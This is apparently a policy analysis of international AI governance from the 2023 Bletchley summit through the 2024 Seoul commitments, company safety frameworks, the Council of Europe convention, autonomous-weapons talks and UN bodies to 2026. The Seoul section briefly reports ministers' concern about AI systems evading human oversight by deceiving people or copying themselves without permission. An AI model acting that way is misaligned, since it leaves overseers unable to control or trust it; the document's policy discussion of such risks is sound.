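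While Sunak chaired the second day's smaller meeting, his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met other ministers. China's science ministry said afterwards that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Britain had not listed him among the participants, and he did not appear in the group photograph. The South China Morning Post also reported that Chinese officials were at Bletchley on both days but were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks. The accounts would be consistent if Wu attended Donelan's meeting and not Sunak's, but a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries' participation.

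### What the Declaration contains

The countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Its opening paragraphs, in the text published by the UK Government, cover much more than the summit's agenda. They mention housing, jobs, education, health and justice, and the need for governments to address human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. The signatories called all these issues "critically important".

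In the central paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories warned that frontier AI could be misused intentionally or cause unintended problems of control, partly because nobody fully understands these models' capabilities or can easily predict them. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify risks such as disinformation. They accepted that the most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. Getting both China and the United States to agree to that statement was probably the summit's main diplomatic achievement.

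The Declaration's commitments are much weaker than its description of the risks. Signatories resolved to identify and understand frontier risks, and to act on them "as appropriate". They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and support an inclusive research network, but the Declaration provides no body, budget or timetable for either. Each country would also develop its own risk-based policies, including better evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and public-sector expertise. The signatories recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws, so almost any policy would comply.

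The signatories affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring those systems are safe, through testing and other measures, but only encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The signatories set a date for only one of their promises, which was to meet again in 2024.

The Declaration sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. It does not mention military uses, the theft of models, or models that developers release openly for anyone to copy and alter. Even the Chinese participants disagreed about open release. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reported that Wu wanted AI technologies made public on open-source terms, while Yi asked whether the open-source tradition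 could continue for large and uncertain models.

### Who signed

The 28 countries and the EU came from every inhabited continent. The third column below shows general-purpose model developers, or their parent companies, on the summit's attendee list.

| Region | Signatories | Developers on the attendee list |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | None |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (US); Cohere (Canada) |
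| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | Alibaba and Tencent (China); Naver (South Korea) |
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom, European Union | Google DeepMind (UK); Mistral (France); Aleph Alpha (Germany) |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) |

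Few of these developers were strictly at the frontier, with models that matched the best in existence. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* places the vast majority of leading laboratories in the United States and the United Kingdom, and describes France's Mistral as only potentially world-leading. Britain's place also depended heavily on Google DeepMind, which an American company owns. The American signature therefore mattered most by far for control over frontier AI in 2023, while China's mattered because its companies had the best prospects of catching up.

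### What followed directly

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes within a week of each other. Sunak announced the British one on 26 October and launched it on the summit's second day. Its first task was to build tests in time for the models due in 2024. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on 1 November. According to CSIS, the British institute would examine new models and do frontier research, while the American one, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would turn that agency's existing guidance on AI risk into practical tests and technical advice for regulators.

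The second day's smaller group then agreed on government testing. Scully (2023) called this a joint agreement that frontier models should undergo safety tests before and after release, in a written statement to Parliament titled *Update on the AI Safety Summit*. The text in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is more cautious. In it, governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries. They planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances" and to share results with other countries where this was safe.

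According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies, for their part, would support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models. Nobody specified which tests, how much access the testers would get, or what would happen if a model failed. The commitment was still a real change, because until then, as Sunak had complained, only the developers had tested new models for safety.

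China did not back the testing plan, and a Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why. The plan's terms may have been part of the reason. Governments were to work with others that had "aligned interests", which does not describe Britain and China well.

All the countries present supported a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing, and participating countries would nominate experts to advise him. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person meeting a year later.

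Participants put off the harder proposals. According to the chair's summary, several wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law eventually. Others proposed that governments treat some models as dangerous until developers had proved them safe, or test models early in training instead of waiting for a finished product. Participants left these ideas for discussion at future summits but did not agree that any summit would decide on them.

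### The critics and the replies

Two days before the summit, trade unions and campaign groups sent Sunak an open letter criticising the guest list. The Open Rights Group, Connected by Data and the Trades Union Congress coordinated the letter, according to the law firm Allen & Overy. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that such critics widely described the summit as a "missed opportunity", partly because it put speculative future risks ahead of harms AI was already causing.

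Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the summit but shared some of this worry. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that governments had neglected the ordinary software flaws that thieves and hostile states exploited every day, while they prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came. He thought exaggerating an existential threat from AI could divert effort in the same way.

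The organisers replied that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on present risks, and that other forums already covered present risks. This is a reasonable defence of a single meeting, but it is less convincing for politics as a whole, because prime ministers have limited time and their officials take priorities from leaders' summits. The societal roundtable and the Declaration's broad opening partly addressed the critics' concerns, but the institutes, the testing plan and the scientific report all began with frontier AI.

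The guest list was easier to criticise. Organisations outside government received their invitations a month or less before the summit, when a British visa took about three weeks on average. Of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on the list, only the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and Argentina's National University of Córdoba were based in Africa or Latin America. The government held four official workshops with British institutions in October to hear from more people, but the last took place only a week before the summit.

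A few poorer countries attended. The signatories represented most of the world's population and economy, according to Scully, but 165 UN member states were absent. In his speech, Wu called for developing countries to have more say in AI governance. Martin expected governments such as Nigeria's and Brazil's to resist what risked looking like an Anglo-American discussion. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, but this funding did not give African countries a say in decisions about frontier models.

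The Declaration also imposed no binding duties. Martha Bennett of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that it would have no real impact on how countries regulate AI. She found more substance in the EU's draft AI Act, President Biden's executive order of 30 October and the G7's code of conduct, published the same day as the order. Sunak had already said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Martin defended Bletchley as "more a conference than a summit" and said the alternative was no meeting at all.

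Bennett was right about the Declaration's legal effect, but governments that disagreed about the nature of the danger could not have negotiated a treaty in two days. A stronger complaint is that the testing statement was also full of qualifications, even though a smaller and friendlier group wrote it.

### The five tests at the end of 2023

The Declaration met the participation criterion because both the United States and China signed it. The testing plan met it only partly, because it included the American government and the leading Western companies but not China.

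Most of the Declaration was too vague to check. The summit's side products were easier to check, because an outsider could see whether the institutes opened, whether Bengio's group published a report and whether South Korea and France held their meetings. The testing plan was only partly checkable. An outsider could find out whether a government had tested a given model, but the companies could defend almost any arrangement as "appropriate".

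Eight weeks was too short a time to judge whether the parties would keep their promises. The promises they had already kept may have required little that they would not have done anyway. Sunak had announced the British institute before the summit began, and the United States had domestic reasons for its executive order. Martin suggested, however, that the British summit had prompted the United States to act. He may be right at least about the timing, since the American vice president announced a new domestic agency in London.

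The summits' future looked promising but fragile. Two countries had agreed to host further meetings, but there was no permanent secretariat, and Britain was running the scientific report through one of its own ministries. No absent state had yet shown its acceptance by joining the Declaration, and the UN had set up its own advisory body on AI in October. According to the chair's summary, participants at Bletchley welcomed that body, so the summits and the UN body were not yet rivals.

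Later assessments of the summit were more favorable than many made at the time. In autumn 2024 Brookings called the safety institutes the most concrete outcome of the Bletchley process, and the Carnegie Endowment judged that inviting China had been politically difficult but correct.

### How much the narrow agenda explains

The short agenda probably helped to bring China and the United States to the same meeting. Most governments want to prevent bioterrorism and keep control of their own AI systems, whereas a meeting about censorship, surveillance or chip exports would have divided them from the start. The short agenda also let the organisers give ministers two days on a subject that most of them barely knew.

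The agenda was equally narrow on both days, but China signed the general text on the first day and did not back the more specific plan on the second. A narrow agenda was therefore not enough to get the rivals to agree on anything demanding. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had arranged the second day for like-minded countries and may not have tried hard to include China.

The Declaration's breadth also complicates the claim, because its paragraphs on human rights, development and the digital divide may have made it easier for Brazil, India or Kenya to sign. If so, a strictly narrow text would have had fewer signatures.

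Other forums also made progress on AI at about the same time. The G7 published its code of conduct two days before the summit, and its concerns included democracy, human rights and diversity. UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, already had a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which, according to the chair's summary, had the broadest international reach of any such text. Breadth had not prevented agreement on either text. A year after ChatGPT's release, leaders wanted to be seen acting on AI, and almost any well-run forum could have benefited. Relations between Washington and Beijing were also improving a little, and later in November Xi Jinping visited the United States for the first time in six years.

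It also helped that nobody came to Bletchley with a record of broken promises from an earlier AI summit, and that signing required very little. Britain put in a good deal of effort too. Sunak accepted a fight with his own party over inviting China, and his two representatives had been talking to governments and companies since early September. Martin presumed that Sunak had also secured American consent to the invitation. A less determined host with the same agenda might well have ended up with a meeting of Western countries only.

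The narrow scope more plausibly explains the practical results than it does the signatures. A new institute can begin testing sooner if it has to examine a few dozen models instead of every use of AI in society, and Bengio's report had a clear subject. The case is still incomplete, because the IPCC, which Sunak took as his model, has produced reports on the whole of climate change since 1990.

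## Seoul, May 2024, and what became of its commitments

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, a little over six months after Bletchley. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The summit was smaller than Bletchley, but it produced company promises that were far more specific than the Bletchley Declaration and had a deadline less than nine months away.

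### Three texts with different signatories

| Text | Who signed | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, with an annex on safety science | Leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, plus the EU | No invitation to the leaders' session |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries, plus the EU | Joined the discussion but did not sign |
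| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East | One Chinese company, Zhipu; two more joined in February 2025 |

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the full government texts. In the Declaration, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and endorsed aims ranging from gender diversity to the UN's development goals. In the annex, they supported a network of AI safety institutes, and the network formed later that year.

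According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so its absence from the leaders' Declaration doesn't show what Beijing would have accepted. Its absence from the ministers' statement tells us more, because Chinese officials, academics and companies came to Seoul and China took part in the ministers' talks on safety, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. British officials did not say why China did not sign.

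The ministers described the dangers more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had. They said an AI system could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help terrorists and other non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

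That plan seems to have lapsed. In January 2025, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, listed three initiatives on which the Paris summit particularly needed progress reports: the companies' safety frameworks, the scientific report and the network of institutes. The list did not include the governments' own thresholds, and no shared thresholds seem to have followed.

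### Whether the wider agenda weakened the summit

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said in his opening speech that the summit would expand the discussion to innovation and inclusivity. Some observers complained that the extra subjects diluted what had made Bletchley unusual among the many international meetings on AI. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint. Attendance and press coverage were also down, though CSIS thought that was normal for an event the hosts had billed as a "mini summit".

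The texts give the complaint only limited support. In the ministers' statement, six numbered paragraphs deal with safety, four with innovation and three with inclusivity, and the safety paragraphs are the most specific. The company commitments cover only frontier AI. The leaders' Declaration fits the complaint better, because it adds little on frontier risks beyond support for the institutes and a mention of the companies' promises.

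The wider agenda at Seoul did not attract many new countries or keep China, although the usual argument for widening an agenda is that it keeps more countries involved. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, 25 also signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which is decent retention for a smaller event. Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time, so the total fell by one. The Bletchley Declaration was not strictly narrow either, so this comparison cannot show how many countries a strictly narrow text would have kept.

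The focus on safety was diluted more at the next summit, in France, than at Seoul. French officials had told CSIS beforehand that safety would be only one of five topics at their summit.

### What the companies promised

The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), xAI and Zhipu. The drafters had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which did not think their absence necessarily meant a lack of interest. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, Britain added NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese.

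A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. The full commitments appear in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Their central steps are as follows:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
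2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It explains how it chose them and gives examples.
3. It describes the measures that will keep risks below those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and "in the extreme" it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
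5. It publishes a framework covering these points before the summit in France, and then reports publicly on how it is carrying the framework out, unless this would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets.

OpenAI's current framework illustrates the sequence. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing the model. If it cannot find such safeguards, it should not release the model.

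The promise to publish a framework is much easier to check than the Bletchley Declaration, since anyone can see whether a company published one on time. The promise not to develop or deploy unacceptably risky models is harder to check, because each company chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with advice from governments only "as appropriate". The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve" as long as they explained the changes publicly. They defined those approaches as everything in the eight numbered paragraphs, which include the promise not to develop or deploy, so on a literal reading a company could drop that promise if it publicly explained why. But the text contains no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful.

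There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test models before release had not yet done so. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

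### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and a company first tried one that September. Anthropic and OpenAI both had one before Seoul, so the main promise required little new from them but more from most of the others. METR's first survey of the policies, in August 2024, examined three. The number had risen to eleven by about the time of the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline made a difference.

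| | Original 16 signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework by about the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) | Magic |
| Framework later in 2025 | None | NVIDIA |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework in December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, TII, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The first row comes from an early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated online list that already included the companies that joined in February. Ten of the original sixteen had therefore published something, counting xAI's draft. METR counted twelve frameworks among all signatories in both March and December 2025.

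That December count seems to be the latest full one, so the total for late 2026 is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, covers seven of the signatories. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still not published a framework more than two years after promising one.

Some of the published frameworks also omit things the companies promised to include. Of the twelve covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contain all three. By this measure, six of the 20 signatories had written the core of the Seoul promise into a framework. Just after the Paris summit,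 the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had already found that most of the original sixteen signatories fell short on at least one part of the promise.

As of AI Frontiers' 2025 article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Yet Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that had not signed in Seoul, published a detailed framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had made similar promises in China. Chinese developers were evidently willing to discuss frontier risks, but signing commitments organised by Britain and Korea did little to make them publish frameworks.

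### What the graders found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the newness of the field does not fully explain the low scores.

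More seriously, they found that the wording was often vague. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and left it unclear who could make the final decision. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. An outsider often cannot predict from such a framework what the company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Under the Seoul text, somebody should be able to assess whether a threshold has been breached, so vague thresholds fall short even of the companies' own standard.

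These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. They also compared a very young industry with old ones that had learned from decades of accidents.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used seven outside reviewers and looked at companies' conduct as well as their documents. In July 2026 the reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and Z.ai a D−, and they failed xAI and Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI, which may have led them to grade harshly. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls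 they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it hardly explains Mistral's missing framework, since Meta was also releasing open models when it signed in Seoul and still published one.

### The retreat from promises to pause

Companies have often rewritten their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy, eight of them since the Seoul summit. The signatories expected their methods to change, so revision alone is not a breach. Some changes were improvements. Google DeepMind added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, and Meta added provisions on loss of control.

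By July 2026, however, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some made pausing conditional on what competitors did. The reviewers singled out version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, and urged the company to restore its earlier pause commitment. The retreat affected the strongest part of the record, since all four companies are among the six whose frameworks had contained the full set of thresholds and halting conditions.

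Whether this broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads the clause that lets approaches evolve. A company that explains its changes publicly can claim to have complied. But Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification, and an unexplained change would breach even that lenient clause.

The companies' reason, familiar from treaties, is that whoever holds back alone loses out to the rest. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. The Seoul promise had required each company to stop regardless of what the others did, whereas the new position makes a pause depend on an international agreement that does not exist.

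### From promises to law

Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report, welcomed the commitments in May 2024 but said regulation would have to accompany them (UK Government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, expected the commitments to help lay the foundation for domestic laws. The EU and California have since made safety frameworks part of their rules.

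In the EU, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Act puts further duties on providers whose models pose systemic risks. These providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Each signatory must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. This requirement is stricter than the Seoul text and gives a public authority specific tiers to examine.

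Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU code, while xAI accepted only its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, though the Act still applies to it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had taken no public position by June 2026. Mistral let the Seoul deadline pass without publishing a framework, but as a signatory of the code it has to give one to a regulator, even if the public never sees it.

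California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must cover their thresholds for catastrophic risk, as well as models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. One weakness of the law is that a company can avoid being held to a promise by removing it from its framework.

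It is hard to tell how much these rules owe to Seoul. Company policies from 2023 already had developers set thresholds and decide in advance what to do on reaching them, and lawmakers could have copied the method from there. The summit probably spread the practice from a few companies to about a dozen, which made it easier for lawmakers to treat it as normal. By 2026 the pressure on companies was coming from the law. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the EU.

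## Treaties and United Nations bodies, 2021 to 2026

European and Californian laws can penalise a company, but only an international agreement can bind other governments. The claim that broad forums stall is mostly about attempts to reach such agreements. The Council of Europe has written a treaty on AI and human rights that covers a wide range of uses, and the UN has set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI for all its members. States have also spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, a very narrow subject, in a forum in Geneva with wide membership.

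### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. One of its committees drew up possible elements of an AI treaty in December 2021, and negotiations began the next year. The EU and eleven non-member states took part, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. China did not, and the Council had expelled Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. The negotiators finished in about two years, and their Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

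A wide agenda evidently did not prevent negotiators from agreeing on a treaty. Its parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy, give people a way to complain, and set up independent oversight. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

The negotiators made the duties much weaker for companies. A party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party only has to address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it may declare that it will use its own measures instead of the treaty's. The convention therefore fully covers a welfare office that uses software to decide who gets benefits, and the contractor that runs the software. A company that trains a frontier model and sells it to the public may face only the measures its own government chooses.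 The weaker duties were a compromise with the United States, which had wanted to exclude private companies unless a state opted to include them.

States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. The convention excludes national defence entirely, along with most research on systems not yet in use. These exemptions cover much of what a forum on frontier AI would discuss.

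The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the EU, Norway and five smaller European states signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and was still not in force at the end of 2025, about 16 months after it opened for signature. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications and took effect in about the same time.

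The convention partly passes the first test, because President Biden's administration signed it but China had no part in it. President Trump's administration has shown no sign of wanting to ratify it. The text is only partly checkable. Parties must report on what they have done, but each government chooses its own measures for companies and is therefore unlikely to fail to carry them out. It is too early to say whether states will keep promises that do not yet bind them. The convention does better on continuity, since a permanent organisation supports it, and states from outside Europe have accepted a text written mostly by Europeans. It also covers harms that the Bletchley organisers deliberately left to others.

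### Autonomous weapons: one subject and 128 states

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and works through separate protocols. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), these cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other weapons. Many states want a new protocol on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

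The parties decide by consensus. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* points out that any single country can block an agreement, so any deal is likely to be limited to what every country will accept. In August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the text then under discussion. That is just over half of the 128 parties, enough to win a simple majority vote but not to reach consensus.

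A consensus rule does not always prevent agreement. In 1995 the parties banned blinding laser weapons before these were common on the battlefield. But few armies thought they needed such lasers, whereas several major powers are investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties set up a formal group of governmental experts. At the December 2021 review conference, the parties could agree only to keep talking. In 2023 they gave the experts the more definite task of formulating elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". This meant the group could draft the contents but could not decide whether they would be legally binding.

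The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the work and drafted a text that delegations revised from 2024 onwards. They had 30 days of formal meetings in three years. The parties' annual meeting in 2025, which set the dates for 2026, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted their report by consensus. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, includes In den Bosch's summary of the report as he presented it. The experts agreed on a description of the weapons, which the American delegate said they had long been unable to do. They agreed that humanitarian law applies and that complying with it requires control and human judgement. They also listed measures to reduce risks over a weapon's lifetime and to keep people accountable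 for its use.

To reach consensus, states left out material that some of them wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the text had lost important paragraphs. Panama regretted that it did not mention ethics or give practical guidance on human control. France wanted more work on legal reviews of modified weapons and on limits to a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

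### The review conference of November 2026

In September, delegations already disagreed about the next step. Austria, South Africa and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Switzerland aimed for a binding instrument. France could accept negotiations but was willing to settle for less. The United States asked for several more years of expert work, with extra sessions and technical subgroups. India also wanted to continue deliberating, and China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Russia saw no convincing case for any new restriction and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control.

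*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two drafts that were circulating by October. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

On 29 October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution that called for negotiations. The Assembly decides by majority vote, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. About as many states, 164, had voted in the same committee in 2023 for a much weaker resolution, which mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report. Russia and India were among the five states that voted against the 2023 resolution.

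The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without persuading the states that mattered most. It gave the experts a two-year mandate to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons. They may recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the parties used the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported a binding agreement while the United States and Russia opposed one.

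The change of verb matters because a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed the parties to aim for binding law. Under the present mandate, the experts could spend two years on a text and then disagree about whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC (2026)). Both are right, since the parties had never before agreed to draw up an instrument, but Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

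The talks pass the first test more clearly than almost any other forum, because the major military powers all take part. They fail the second for now, because the agreed elements bind no one and an inspector could not easily tell whether a commander had exercised enough judgement over a weapon. States have promised little beyond more meetings, so they have few promises to keep. However, the work has continued for twelve years and through several wars. As for acceptance by outsiders, the 163 votes for a treaty suggest that most states object to the pace of the talks, not their purpose.

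The Geneva talks are a difficult case for the argument that a short agenda makes agreement easier. They cover a single class of weapons, which is narrower than anything discussed at Bletchley, yet the experts still needed three years to agree on a non-binding text. Although the agenda was short, powerful states expected to gain from keeping their freedom to act. The Nuclear Security Summits had got results partly by leaving out military programmes. A forum on frontier AI would do better where governments already want restraint, such as in keeping instructions for making weapons from terrorists, than where they see an advantage over each other.

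The veto's one real merit is that it keeps Russia in the talks, because other states cannot outvote it there. Russia left the Nuclear Security Summits after annexing Crimea, but it has stayed in the CCW throughout its war in Ukraine and in September called it the best possible platform. States frustrated by the veto could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did on landmines, and would probably finish sooner. But South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them, and South Korea and India also spoke against splitting the work. A treaty without Russia, the United States, China and India would not cover the armies it was most needed for.

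### The Global Digital Compact

The UN's main work on AI began with the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the whole Pact without a vote. Two of the Compact's promises on AI, to create a scientific panel and to hold a regular dialogue among governments, were specific enough to check.

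The case for a universal body rested partly on the exclusion of many countries from other initiatives. A UN advisory group found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Natorski similarly finds that only a few states participate continuously in the most significant international work on AI, despite the large number of frameworks. Twenty-eight countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and most of the others could take part in such discussions only through the UN.

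In August 2025 the Assembly settled the details, again without a vote. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may come from any one country. The Assembly limited both bodies to civilian AI, so their work does not overlap with the weapons talks.

| Body | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects every year | Prescribe policy or study military AI |
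| Global Dialogue | Bring governments, companies and others together to compare approaches | Make rules that bind anyone |
| General Assembly | Create such bodies and adopt recommendations by majority | Impose AI rules on its members |
| Security Council | Bind every UN member on matters of peace and security | Act against the veto of a permanent member |

The Security Council, which has also discussed AI, is the only one of these bodies with real power over states. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto its resolutions, so on AI it faces much the same obstacle as the CCW.

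### The American objection, and the first year's work

The consensus on the UN's role ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and more than 70 states did not vote. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Michael Kratsios had similarly told the Security Council in September 2025 that he rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

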